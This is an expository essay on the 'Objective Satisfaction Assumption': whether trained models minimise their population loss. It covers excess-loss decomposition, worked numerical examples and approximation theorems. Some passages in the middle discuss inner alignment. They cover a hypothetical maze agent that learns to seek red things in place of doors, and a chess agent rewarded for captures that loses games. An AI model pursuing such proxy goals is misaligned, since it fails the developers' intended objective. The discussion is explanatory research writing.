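# The Objective Satisfaction Assumption: why learned models need not solve the population learning problem

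## What it means for a trained model to satisfy its objective

To train a model, developers choose a numerical measure of performance, called the objective, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to improve it. The Objective Satisfaction Assumption (OSA) is that training succeeds completely, so that no function of any kind would score better than the trained model across all the situations it will meet in use, including those missing from its training data. Maier, Maier and David (2025) named the assumption in *Take Goodhart Seriously* and argued that limited capacity, finite data and imperfect optimisation make it false in practice.

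Suppose a company wants a phone app that classifies a photograph of a mushroom as "edible" or "poisonous". For training data, it collects 50,000 photographs and pays mycologists to label them. The model is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns the pixels of a photograph into an answer. A loss function scores how bad each answer is. The simplest, the zero–one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss over a set of photographs is the share the model gets wrong. The training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss.

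Training can use only the 50,000 photographs in the training set, but the company cares about the photographs its customers will take next autumn. The empirical distribution gives each training photograph equal weight and every other photograph none. The population distribution describes how often each possible picture will turn up next autumn and what the mushroom in it will really be, and nobody has access to it. The population objective is the average loss over the population distribution. The empirical objective is the average loss over the training data, plus any terms the developers add. The usual addition is a regulariser, such as a penalty on large weights, which steers training towards simpler functions that are less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

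The hypothesis class is the set of functions that a given network can represent with some setting of its weights. This set is very large but does not contain every function. A minimiser is a function with the lowest loss that any function can achieve, which may well be above zero. Suppose one in ten of the customers' photographs shows a small brown mushroom from either of two species that look identical in pictures, and 70 per cent of those specimens are edible. Since no function of the pixels can tell the two species apart, the best rule under the zero–one loss is to answer "edible" for every such mushroom, which is wrong for 3 per cent of all photographs. A model that did this and made no other mistakes would minimise the population objective over all functions. Such a function is called a Bayes optimum.

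### The assumption in symbols

Maier and colleagues describe training as a search through a set $\Theta$ for the $\theta$ that makes the empirical objective as small as possible. That objective is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(f_\theta) = \tilde{\mathcal{E}}(f_\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(f_\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is one setting of the weights, $\Theta$ is the set of all settings, and $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes with those weights. The experience term $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ carries the feedback from the data; for the mushroom app it is the share of training photographs the network gets wrong. $\Omega$ is the regulariser and $\lambda$ a number that fixes how much it counts. The tilde marks quantities that depend on the empirical distribution. Take the tilde away, let the search range over the set $\mathcal{F}_\infty$ of all functions instead of one network's hypothesis class, and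 the result is the population learning problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\infty} \mathcal{L}(f) := \mathcal{E}(f)$$

The regulariser has gone because, on Maier and colleagues' account, developers need it only to make up for scarce data and computing power. With the true distribution in hand, the experience term alone would settle which functions are best. Now write $\hat\theta$ for the weights that training really returns. The OSA is the claim that

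$$f_{\hat\theta} \in \arg\min_{\mathcal{F}_\infty} \mathcal{L}$$

where the arg min is the set of all minimisers. It is a set because there may be several. Two classifiers that disagree only about photographs no customer will ever take have the same population loss, so the OSA puts no constraint at all on what a model does in situations of zero probability.

The condition must be met exactly, so an app with an error rate of 3 per cent would meet it, but one with an error rate of 3.01 per cent would not. One of Maier and colleagues' illustrations therefore needs a qualification. They point out that any image classifier will misclassify some images, but a Bayes optimum can do so too, as the brown mushrooms show. The OSA is false if the trained model has positive excess loss, which is its population loss minus that of the Bayes optimum.

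The scheme is a simplification of one by Hu and Xing (2021), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, who wanted a single formula from which to derive as many learning algorithms as possible. In the simpler form of their "standard equation", training looks for the $q$ and $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\alpha\,H(q) + \beta\,D(q, p_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_q[f]$$

The model is $p_\theta$, and $q$ is an auxiliary distribution that serves as its teacher. The experience function $f$ gives high values to outcomes that match the data or earn reward, so the last term pulls $q$ towards such outcomes. The middle term measures the distance between teacher and model and pulls the model towards the teacher. The first term rewards $q$ for staying spread out, which keeps it from becoming more certain than the experience warrants. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. Maier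 and colleagues combine these into one experience term and one regulariser, leaving out the details they consider irrelevant to their purpose. This seems to lose little, because the OSA is about whether training solves its problem, whereas Hu and Xing's formula only defines the problem. Hu and Xing leave the theory of learnability and generalisation to future work.

### Photographs, text and rewards

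The mushroom app is a case of supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Developers seldom train on the zero–one loss itself, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives the algorithm no direction in which to adjust them. They have the network output probabilities and use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The population minimiser then assigns a probability of 70 per cent to "edible" for the brown mushrooms. Hu and Xing recover this kind of training by setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ close to zero. The teacher $q$ then becomes the empirical distribution, and training reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the training labels most probable.

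Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Hu and Xing treat this as supervised learning that needs no human annotation, because software splits each text into a part to predict, which serves as the label, and a part to predict it from. The loss is again cross-entropy. The population minimiser gives each possible next token exactly the probability with which it follows the text so far. Its loss stays well above zero because people can continue most sentences in many ways.

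The population is harder to define for a language model than in the mushroom example. Maier and colleagues define it as the situations the model will face after deployment, which for a chatbot means users' questions and half-finished code. One could also define it as the supply of web pages and books from which the developers drew their sample, in which case the OSA is a weaker assumption. Developers also usually follow pretraining with other stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that stage, a second network learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is trained to earn high predicted ratings, with a penalty for drifting too far from the previous stage. Maier and colleagues describe the outcome as a blend of partially conflicting objectives, so one has to choose an objective before asking whether the OSA holds for such a model.

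In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment changes state, and the agent receives a number called the reward rather than a correct answer to copy. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* describes, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an office robot that collects empty cans. Its reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. With a full battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one; with a low battery it can also recharge. Its policy is the rule that maps the state of the battery to an action. The return is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less, and the loss is minus the expected return. The real office corresponds to the population, and the simulator or the training runs correspond to the empirical distribution. In problems with finitely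 many states, actions and rewards, at least one policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, and there can be many such policies.

Unlike the photographs, the robot's data depend on the weights, because its policy affects which states it reaches. Hu and Xing allow for this by letting the experience function depend on $\theta$. States the agent rarely visits then contribute little to the objective. Sutton and Barto remark that Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, plays with exceptional skill but might make very bad decisions in positions that never occur in games against experts.

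Any deployed model can have a related effect on its surroundings. A recommender system changes what its users like, which changes the distribution it will face later. Maier and colleagues discuss this effect, known as performativity, but treat the population distribution as fixed.

### Whether anyone believes it

Antoine Maier and David work at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and Aude Maier is a doctoral student at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne. They published the paper in October 2025. In the announcement, Maier and Maier describe it as an argument, based on existing mathematical results, for caution about how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, since too much optimisation could lead to loss of control. They found no earlier name for the assumption, but they say the limits of learning algorithms are well known.

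The main sign they give that people hold the assumption is that the field describes reinforcement learning as a method that produces agents whose goal is to maximise the expected return. They cite Sutton and Barto, winners of the 2024 Turing Award, whose book they call the most influential introduction to the subject. In the first chapter, Sutton and Barto write, "The agent's sole objective is to maximize the total reward it receives", and in the third, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." The *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook likewise gives the agent a "goal of maximizing accumulated reward".

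But towards the end of the same chapter, Sutton and Barto observe that an agent that learns an optimal policy has done very well, and that in practice this "rarely happens" because memory and computing time run out first. They call optimality an ideal that agents can only approximate. In their opening chapter, they also warn that "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and a class of methods for solving it, and that many confusions come from mixing up the two. The sentences about the agent's sole objective read most naturally as statements of the problem.

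Few people defend the OSA as a literal belief about trained models, and the book that Maier and colleagues quote does not support it. Their better point is that people acknowledge the errors and then reason as though the errors had no consequences, but they offer no survey or count to show how common this is. Sutton and Barto do provide a small example. Right after the sentence about what the agent always learns, they conclude that designers must choose rewards so that an agent that maximises them also achieves the designers' goals. That is good advice whether or not the OSA holds, but a designer who thought it was the whole job would work hard on the reward and never check what training produced.

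Alignment researchers have used the same idealisation knowingly. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines an "outer aligned" objective solely in terms of the models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data". This definition isolates the quality of the objective, and it misleads only if someone applies the result to a real model that never came near the limit.

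### Scoring well and having the objective as a goal

Saying that a model "satisfies" its objective can mean two things. On the score reading, the model's loss is as low as it can be. On the aim reading, the model has the objective as its own goal and chooses its outputs to achieve it. The arg min formula expresses only the score reading. The phrase about agents "whose goal" is to maximise return, taken at face value, expresses the aim reading, so it is imperfect evidence for the assumption that Maier and colleagues go on to define.

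In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that rate highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it runs no search and has no objective. They say the same is generally true of image classifiers. A mushroom-identification app with the lowest possible loss would therefore satisfy its objective in the sense of scoring well on it, but would have no aim. The same would be true of a table listing the best move for every position in noughts and crosses, and Sutton and Barto say a policy can be a simple lookup table.

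Conversely, a model can pursue an objective without achieving the best possible score on it. Suppose training produced a chess network that looks several moves ahead for lines that end in checkmate. Winning is its explicit objective, but it will still lose games that perfect play would have saved, because no computer can work out the optimal moves in chess.

A model can also reach the top score while pursuing a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and trains in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that aims to reach red things collects the full reward. If all the mazes it will ever enter have red doors, it minimises the population objective, so the OSA is true on the score reading and false on the aim reading. If some of those mazes have blue doors and red objects that are not doors, its score drops and the OSA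 is false on both readings.

Some plans for making AI safe depend on the trained model aiming at its objective. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes an essay in which the researcher Alex Turner criticised a strategy of this kind that he considered prevalent. The strategy is to capture what people want in a loss function, train on it, and get the AI to care exclusively about optimising that objective. Turner objected that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

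Existing terminology does not distinguish the two readings. Maier and colleagues report that "inner misalignment" is used for the difference between the trained model and the Bayes optimum, which would apply to any classifier with excess loss. Hubinger and colleagues originally defined inner alignment as closing the gap between the training objective and the objective that a learned optimiser pursues. If the mushroom app is not an optimiser, it has no such gap, even if it misclassifies many photographs.

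### When the objective itself is wrong

The zero–one loss penalises the mushroom app equally for calling a good chanterelle poisonous and for calling a death cap edible. Its minimiser therefore answers "edible" for the small brown mushrooms, even though three in ten of them are poisonous. The OSA could hold exactly for this app, and its recommendations would still poison people. This fault in the objective is called misspecification, which means that the population objective differs from what the developer wants.

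To isolate the problem, Maier and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that the OSA is true. They turn the loss into a score, $\mathcal{M} := \exp(-\mathcal{L})$, so that higher is better, and write $\mathcal{G}$ for a second score that measures how well a model meets everything the developer intends. In their view, $\mathcal{M}$ will never coincide with $\mathcal{G}$, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave awkward cases implicit. A model with no excess loss may therefore still be far from the best one as measured by $\mathcal{G}$. How serious this is surely varies with the task. For the brown mushrooms, changing one number in the loss fixes the problem. Once the loss weights a missed poisonous mushroom more than 7/3 times as heavily as a false alarm, the minimiser switches its answer to "poisonous". Sutton and Barto give a harder case, a chess agent that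 earns reward for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. For an assistant that should be truthful and fair as well as helpful, nobody knows how to write down the right formula.

The two faults can offset each other. Suppose the app is still trained on the zero–one loss but falls short of the minimum because it answers "poisonous" for every small brown mushroom. Its error rate is 7 per cent instead of 3, so the OSA is false of it, but it is safer to use.

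## The excess-loss decomposition and the conditions for a perfect solution

A model's excess loss measures how far training fell short but doesn't identify the cause. If a mushroom identification app makes four more mistakes per hundred photographs than the Bayes optimum, the network may be too small, the training set too small or the training run too short. In the 1970s Vapnik and Chervonenkis separated the effect of a restricted hypothesis class from the effect of limited data. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added a term for imperfect optimisation. Maier and colleagues base their case against the OSA on this three-part split.

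### Splitting the excess loss

The derivation uses two functions besides the trained model $f_{\hat\theta}$ and the Bayes optimum $f^*$. The best function in the class, with weights $\theta^*$, has the lowest population loss of all the functions the network can represent. The empirical minimiser, with weights $\tilde\theta^*$, has the lowest empirical objective. Developers know neither of them, but each has a definite population loss, so one can subtract that loss from the excess loss and add it back. The result is

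$$\text{excess loss} = E_{\text{app}} + E_{\text{est}} + E_{\text{opt}}$$

where the approximation error $E_{\text{app}}$ is $\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*)$, the estimation error $E_{\text{est}}$ is $\mathcal{L}(f_{\tilde\theta^*}) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*})$, and the optimisation error $E_{\text{opt}}$ is $\mathcal{L}(f_{\hat\theta}) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\tilde\theta^*})$.

The approximation error depends only on the hypothesis class and would remain with infinite data and computing time. The estimation error arises because the function that does best on the sample is usually not the one that does best in the population. It also includes any effect of the regulariser, because the regulariser is part of the empirical objective. The optimisation error is the change in population loss from returning the algorithm's final function instead of the exact empirical minimiser.

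*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) points out that the equation holds for any loss function, because the added and subtracted terms cancel. The equation requires only that the minimisers exist.

### Budgets of data and time

Bottou and Bousquet used the split to work out how a developer should spend limited resources. The developer chooses a hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$, a number $n$ of training examples and a tolerance $\rho$, which is how far above its minimum the training loss may be when the algorithm stops. The aim is to solve

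$$\min_{\mathcal{F},\,\rho,\,n}\; E_{\text{app}} + E_{\text{est}} + E_{\text{opt}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad n \le n_{\max}, \quad T(\mathcal{F}, \rho, n) \le T_{\max}$$

where $T$ is the computing time and each error is now an average over the random choice of training sample. A larger class lowers the approximation error, but it typically raises the estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower the estimation error and also take longer. A looser tolerance saves time and typically raises the optimisation error.

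If the examples run out before the computing time does, Bottou and Bousquet call the problem small-scale. The developer can then make the optimisation error negligible and has only to balance the other two. Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, a lecture at New York University, shows this balance on an artificial problem, since on a real one nobody knows the population distribution. Points fall evenly over a square. On one side of the diagonal 90 per cent of them are orange and the rest blue, and on the other side the proportions are reversed. The Bayes optimum answers "orange" on the first side and "blue" on the other, and it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The models are decision trees, which classify a point by asking a series of questions such as "is the first coordinate above 0.4?". Each question cuts the square horizontally or vertically, so a tree can follow the diagonal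 only in steps, and the number of questions in a row (the depth) limits how fine the steps are. Rosenberg trained trees on 1,024 points:

| Depth | Lowest possible error rate at this depth | Approximation error | Error rate of the trained tree | Estimation plus optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.144 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.106 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.042 |
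| 8 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.162 | 0.060 |

Increasing the depth from 4 to 8 removes nearly all the approximation error, but the trained tree gets worse. With 8,192 points, the error rate at depth 8 falls to 0.121, lower than that of any tree in the table.

In a large-scale problem, the main limit is computing time. Bottou and Bousquet compared ordinary gradient descent, which looks at every training example before each adjustment of the weights, with stochastic gradient descent, which looks at one example picked at random. To bring the training loss within $\rho$ of its minimum, ordinary gradient descent needs time that grows only with $\log(1/\rho)$, while the stochastic version needs time proportional to $1/\rho$. But stochastic gradient descent reduces population loss faster, because it doesn't spend time minimising the training loss more accurately than the sample justifies. If the developer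 wants the estimation and optimisation errors together to be about $\varepsilon$, then under the least favourable statistical assumption they consider, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the computing time by more than a hundred for ordinary gradient descent and by only ten for stochastic gradient descent. These results concern upper bounds on the errors, in the limit of large problems, for models that are linear in their parameters and have convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), so they don't cover neural networks.

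### A line fitted to a parabola

In that analysis, stopping early pays because it saves time for other things. It can also lower the population loss when time is free, as a small example shows. Let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1, let $y = x^2$ exactly, and let the hypothesis class be the straight lines $a + bx$, with the squared difference between prediction and truth as the loss. Since $x$ and $x^3$ average 0, $x^2$ averages 1/3 and $x^4$ averages 1/5, the population loss works out as

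$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = \tfrac{4}{45} + \left(a - \tfrac13\right)^2 + \tfrac{b^2}{3}$$

The best line is therefore the flat line $y = 1/3$. Suppose the training data are the two points at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The line $y = x$ goes through both, so it is the empirical minimiser, with a training loss of zero. Gradient descent starts at $a = b = 0$ and works on the mean squared error, $\tfrac12\left[a^2 + (a+b-1)^2\right]$. Both partial derivatives are −1 at the start, so one step of size 0.25 leads to $a = b = 0.25$.

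| Function | $a$ | $b$ | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimum, $x^2$ | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Best line | 1/3 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.089 |
| Empirical minimiser | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.533 |
| Gradient descent after one step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.117 |

If training stops after that one step, the approximation error is 0.089, the estimation error is 0.533 − 0.089 = 0.444, and the optimisation error is 0.117 − 0.533 = −0.417. Up to rounding, they sum to the excess loss of 0.117. Both training points happen to come from the right half of the parabola, where the curve rises, and the exact fit extends that rise to the left half, where the curve falls. After one step, the model makes only a little of this mistake. A second step lowers the training loss to 0.098 but raises the population loss to 0.136, and further steps take it towards 0.533.

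### The sign of the optimisation error

Maier and colleagues state that the OSA holds if and only if all three terms are zero. They also state that all three are nonnegative, but this is guaranteed only for the approximation and estimation errors. The approximation error cannot be negative because no function in the class can beat the best function overall, and the estimation error cannot be negative because the empirical minimiser belongs to the class and so cannot beat the best function in it. The optimisation error compares population losses, and it can be negative because the empirical minimiser is guaranteed to be best only on the empirical objective. Rosenberg makes this point in the lecture and adds that the corresponding difference in training loss cannot be negative.

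The sign of the optimisation error depends on the sample. If the two training points are at $x = \pm 0.577$, both have $y = 1/3$, and the exact fit is the best line. One gradient step stops short of that line, at $a = 1/6$ and $b = 0$, so the optimisation error is +0.028. Averaging over samples, as Bottou and Bousquet do, does not rule out a negative optimisation error. Over all pairs of points drawn at random, the estimation error of the exact fit averages 0.444 and the optimisation error of the single step averages −0.400. Their statement that the optimisation error is comparable in size to $\rho$ rests on upper bounds, which limit how much a loose tolerance can raise the population loss but not how much it can lower it.

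*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining the optimisation error as the gap in training loss, which is never negative and is 0.156 in the example. The terms then no longer add up to the excess loss. Instead, the excess loss is at most the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error, and twice the largest difference between training loss and population loss anywhere in the class. Such bounds can be very loose. If $a$ and $b$ are restricted to values from 0 to 1, which still allows every line in the table, the bound for this sample is 1.31, about eleven times the true excess loss.

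This decomposition is not equivalent to the better-known one into bias and variance, although Brown and Ali found numerous sources that treat them as equivalent. Bias measures how far the average of the models trained on many different samples lies from the optimum, and variance measures how much the individual models scatter around that average. When one fits lines exactly to random pairs of points on the parabola, the average line is $y = 0$. The bias is then 0.200 and the variance 0.333, whereas the approximation error is 0.089 and the average estimation error 0.444. Both pairs add up to 0.533. Brown and Ali show that with other hypothesis classes, the bias can be zero even though no function in the class is good enough, because an average of models may lie outside the class. A model family with zero bias may therefore still be unable to satisfy the OSA.

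The OSA holds exactly when the three terms sum to zero. The approximation error cannot be negative. Neither can the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors, which is the trained model's population loss minus that of the best function in the class. So the approximation error must be zero, and the other two must either both be zero or cancel. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the hypothesis class consists of the rules "always heads" and "always tails", and the loss is the zero–one loss. If a sample of 11 flips contains only 5 heads, the empirical minimiser is "always tails", and the estimation error is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An algorithm that starts from "always heads" and stops before changing its answer has an optimisation error of −0.8. It returns the true optimum, so the OSA holds even though neither error is zero.

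An exact cancellation would be a fluke in a network with millions of weights, so the correction does little to support the OSA in practice. It matters more for how one thinks about training. Maier and colleagues list early stopping as a way developers deliberately leave some optimisation error. Early stopping may bring the model closer to the population objective than the exact empirical minimiser would be, whereas the signs they give the terms imply that it always moves the model further away.

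### The ideal conditions

Maier and colleagues also describe an idealised case in which the OSA would be true. The hypothesis class contains every function, the training distribution is the population distribution, the weight $\lambda$ on the regulariser shrinks to zero, and the algorithm has enough computing power to find the global minimum. The approximation error is then zero because the class contains every function. The estimation error is zero because, with the true distribution and no regulariser, the empirical and population objectives are the same function. The algorithm adds no optimisation error because it finds the global minimum.

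The condition on $\lambda$ is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer fits lines to the parabola using the full population distribution but adds a penalty of $\lambda a^2$. The minimum moves from $a = 1/3$ to $a = 1/(3 + 3\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $a$ is 0.303 and the population loss is 0.0009 higher than the best line's, regardless of the amount of data. A penalty on $b^2$ alone would not change the solution, since the best line already has $b = 0$.

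If several functions have the same lowest loss, the regulariser favours the one with the smallest penalty, no matter how small $\lambda$ becomes. So the claim by Maier and colleagues that the experience term would entirely determine the model's behaviour in the ideal case is true only where these functions agree.

Meeting one condition without the others may make the learned function worse. In an example from NYU's *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework*, the opening lecture of a 2026 machine-learning course, $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the right answer is always 1. The training points are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the hypothesis class is unlimited. One function in the class returns 1 at those three points and 0 everywhere else. It has zero training loss, so it is an empirical minimiser, but it is wrong with probability 1 on a new input. If the class contains only constant functions,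 the empirical minimiser on the same three points is the constant 1, which is correct for every input.

The constant function 1 is another member of the unlimited class with zero training loss. Brown and Ali note that two empirical minimisers always have equal training losses but may have different population losses. In this example, the estimation error is 1 or 0 depending on which minimiser is the reference, and the optimisation error changes by the opposite amount, so the excess loss stays the same. Large networks often have many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well, so how their excess loss is divided between estimation error and optimisation error is partly a matter of convention.

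### Eleven flips and two losses

The ideal conditions are sufficient for the OSA but not necessary. Suppose the algorithm chooses between the same two rules for the coin by picking whichever outcome came up more often in 11 flips. With a probability of about 99.97 per cent, at least 6 of the flips are heads, and the algorithm returns "always heads", the true optimum. It does so even though the training distribution cannot match the population distribution, since 90 per cent of 11 flips is 9.9 heads, which is not a whole number. The algorithm does not need unlimited capacity either. If the predictor also receives the day of the week as an input, there are many more possible functions, but the two constant rules still include the best of them. The algorithm also need not find the global minimum of the training loss, as the earlier example of the unlucky sample with 5 heads illustrates.

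Finite data rarely cause an error here because minimising the zero–one loss requires only identifying the more likely outcome. The frequency in the sample can be too low by nearly 40 percentage points, or too high by any amount, without changing the prediction. In the remaining 0.03 per cent of samples, the excess loss is 0.8, so the average over all samples is about 0.0002, even though nearly every run ends in a perfect solution. The OSA is a claim about one trained model, and a positive expected excess loss does not refute it for that model.

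Now let the model state a probability $q$ of heads, and score it with the cross-entropy loss, also called the log loss. The population loss is

$$-0.9\,\ln q - 0.1\,\ln(1-q)$$

and its only minimum is at $q = 0.9$. The empirical minimiser is the observed frequency $k/11$, where $k$ is the number of heads. No whole number $k$ makes this 0.9, so the OSA fails for every possible sample of 11 flips. The size of the failure varies enormously. With 10 heads, the likeliest result, the excess loss is only 0.0005. With 9 heads it is 0.026. With 11 heads, which has a probability of 31 per cent, the model gives tails no chance at all, and its population loss is infinite. Under the zero–one loss, the same 11 heads lead to the perfect answer.

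The failure to find an exact solution is partly an accident of using eleven flips. With ten, there is a 39 per cent chance of exactly 9 heads, which would give a perfect solution. If the coin's true probability of heads were irrational, the proportion of heads in a finite number of flips could never match it.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) finds a similar contrast in a more realistic model. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and "overparameterised" here means that it has more weights than the data can determine. When the labels are noisy and gradient descent runs to its limit, the population log loss is unbounded, although the error rate may still approach the best possible as the amount of data grows. If gradient descent stops at a suitable point, both the log loss and the error rate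 approach their optimum. Under the paper's assumptions, the excess log loss limits the excess error rate, so a model with nearly perfect probabilities also makes nearly the fewest possible mistakes. The reverse does not hold, because a model can make the fewest possible mistakes with very poor probabilities.

### Whether misclassified images must exist

Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective, and give as an example that "misclassified images must exist in computer vision". Neither statement implies the other. Suppose every picture has one right label and a classifier always gives that label a probability of 99 per cent. Its log loss is 0.01, while the Bayes optimum has a loss of zero, so the OSA is false for the training objective. But the classifier labels every image correctly. Conversely, as with the small brown mushrooms, mistakes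 are a sign that the OSA is false only if a better function would have avoided them.

The decomposition also does not prove that avoidable mistakes must exist. There are 19,683 ways to fill a noughts-and-crosses grid with noughts, crosses and blanks, and a model could learn from the complete list which of them contain a winning row. Identifying mushrooms is harder because no such list exists and the boundary between species is intricate. These difficulties make it nearly certain, though not mathematically necessary, that the app will misidentify the mushroom in some customer's photograph.

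The case against the OSA is stronger for models that output probabilities, because an exact solution requires every probability to be exactly right. A proof would still have to cover all three errors together, and such proofs are uncommon. According to *Approximation, Estimation and Optimization Errors for a Deep Neural Network*, one reason is that the standard theories make conflicting assumptions, since theorists understand optimisation best when a network has more weights than examples, while the classical results on estimation need more examples than weights. Most of these theories also give upper bounds, which can show that the excess loss is small. Showing that it is above zero takes a lower bound or a direct argument like the one about 9.9 heads.

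### What a perfect solution leaves open

Even when the OSA holds, the model can be wrong wherever outcomes are noisy, and the perfect forecast of 0.9 still has a log loss of 0.325. If heads and tails were equally likely, "always heads" and "always tails" would both minimise the zero–one loss, so the OSA would hold for either, although they predict opposite outcomes for every flip.

A Bayes optimum can take any values on a set of inputs with probability zero. In the parabola example, a function that returns $x^2$ between −1 and 1 and a million at $x = 2$ is a Bayes optimum, just as $x^2$ is. When inputs vary continuously, a Bayes optimum can take any values even at the training inputs, because any finite set of points has probability zero. In the NYU example, a function that returns 0 at the three training points and 1 everywhere else minimises the population objective but gets every training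 example wrong.

The OSA constrains the mushroom app only on photographs that the company counted as part of the population. If the company defined the population as its customers' photographs from next autumn, and a poisonous species first reaches the country a year later, the OSA doesn't constrain what the app will call that species. If a species is in the population but rare, an exact minimiser must still give the best available answer for every picture of it that has a positive probability. But if photographs of that species make up one in a million, an app that gets all of them wrong and is otherwise perfect has an excess loss of at most 0.000001.

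## Limited capacity: what a model of fixed size cannot represent

Maier and colleagues argue that every real model has some approximation error. They accept that large enough networks can probably approximate a very broad range of functions, but say the approximation becomes perfect only in the limit of infinite size. Whether they are right depends on the target function and sometimes on the loss.

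### Universal approximation theorems

The simplest neural networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results. In 1989 Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that with S-shaped activation functions and enough hidden units, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any accuracy. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that the activation function need not be S-shaped. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) restates their result for continuous activation functions, which work if and only if they are not polynomials. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree 2, for example, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many units it has.

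The usual activation function today is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With one input and $k$ ReLU units, a network's graph is a line with at most $k$ bends. If the target is again the parabola $y = x^2$ between −1 and 1, the lowest possible population loss for an even number of units is

$$\frac{4}{45\,(k+1)^4}$$

With no units this is 4/45, the loss of the best straight line. With ten it is about 0.000006, and no finite number of units brings it to zero, as Maier and colleagues expect. But if the activation function is squaring, a single unit computes $x^2$ exactly. Networks with this activation are not universal approximators, because squaring is a polynomial, but they have no approximation error for this target.

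The theorems guarantee that some large enough network exists, but not that training will find it. They also apply only within the region. Far enough from zero, any ReLU network's graph is a straight line, and its distance from the parabola grows without limit. The theorems usually assume a continuous target too, whereas the right label for a photograph can change abruptly from "edible" to "poisonous". A continuous function cannot closely match a jump everywhere, but its large errors can be confined to a strip so narrow that the average error is tiny.

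The jump does not matter for digital photographs, because there are only finitely many possible pictures. Some finite network therefore gives the best label for every picture, and its approximation error under the zero–one loss is exactly zero. This contradicts the claim that only infinite models can reach zero approximation error, but it is little help to a developer, because even at 32 by 32 pixels there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour pictures.

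Similar theorems cover transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds to every vector a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers whose input encodes each token's position can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences of the same length, again on a closed, bounded region. Their proof in effect builds a giant lookup table. *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation* (2020) summarises the first step, which cuts the region into small cubes and replaces the target with a function that is constant on each cube.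 As *Sampled Transformer for Point Sets* (2023) explains, attention layers then give each token a number that is unique to the sequence it stands in, and the small networks turn that number into the desired output.

### How size grows with the number of inputs

The size of the table needed depends on how quickly the target can change. Suppose the target has $D$ inputs between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most $t$ when no input changes by more than $t$ (a Lipschitz condition). If we cut the region into cubes of side 0.2 and use the target's value at the centre of each cube, the error is at most 0.1, because no coordinate of a point is more than 0.1 from the centre of its cube. This takes $5^D$ cubes, and an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1/(2\varepsilon))^D$. The proof in *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) partitions the region in a similar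 way and uses attention heads, the units that compute the weighted averages, to detect which part the input lies in, so the network it constructs grows with the number of parts.

No construction can avoid growth of this kind. We can cut the region into $4^D$ cubes of side 0.25 and consider targets that are zero on the faces of every cube and either rise to 0.125 or fall to −0.125 at its centre. These targets can all satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and there are $2^{4^D}$ of them. Any two differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cube, so no function is within 0.1 of both. A network that can approximate all of them this closely needs a different setting of its weights for each, so its weights must take up at least $4^D$ bits.

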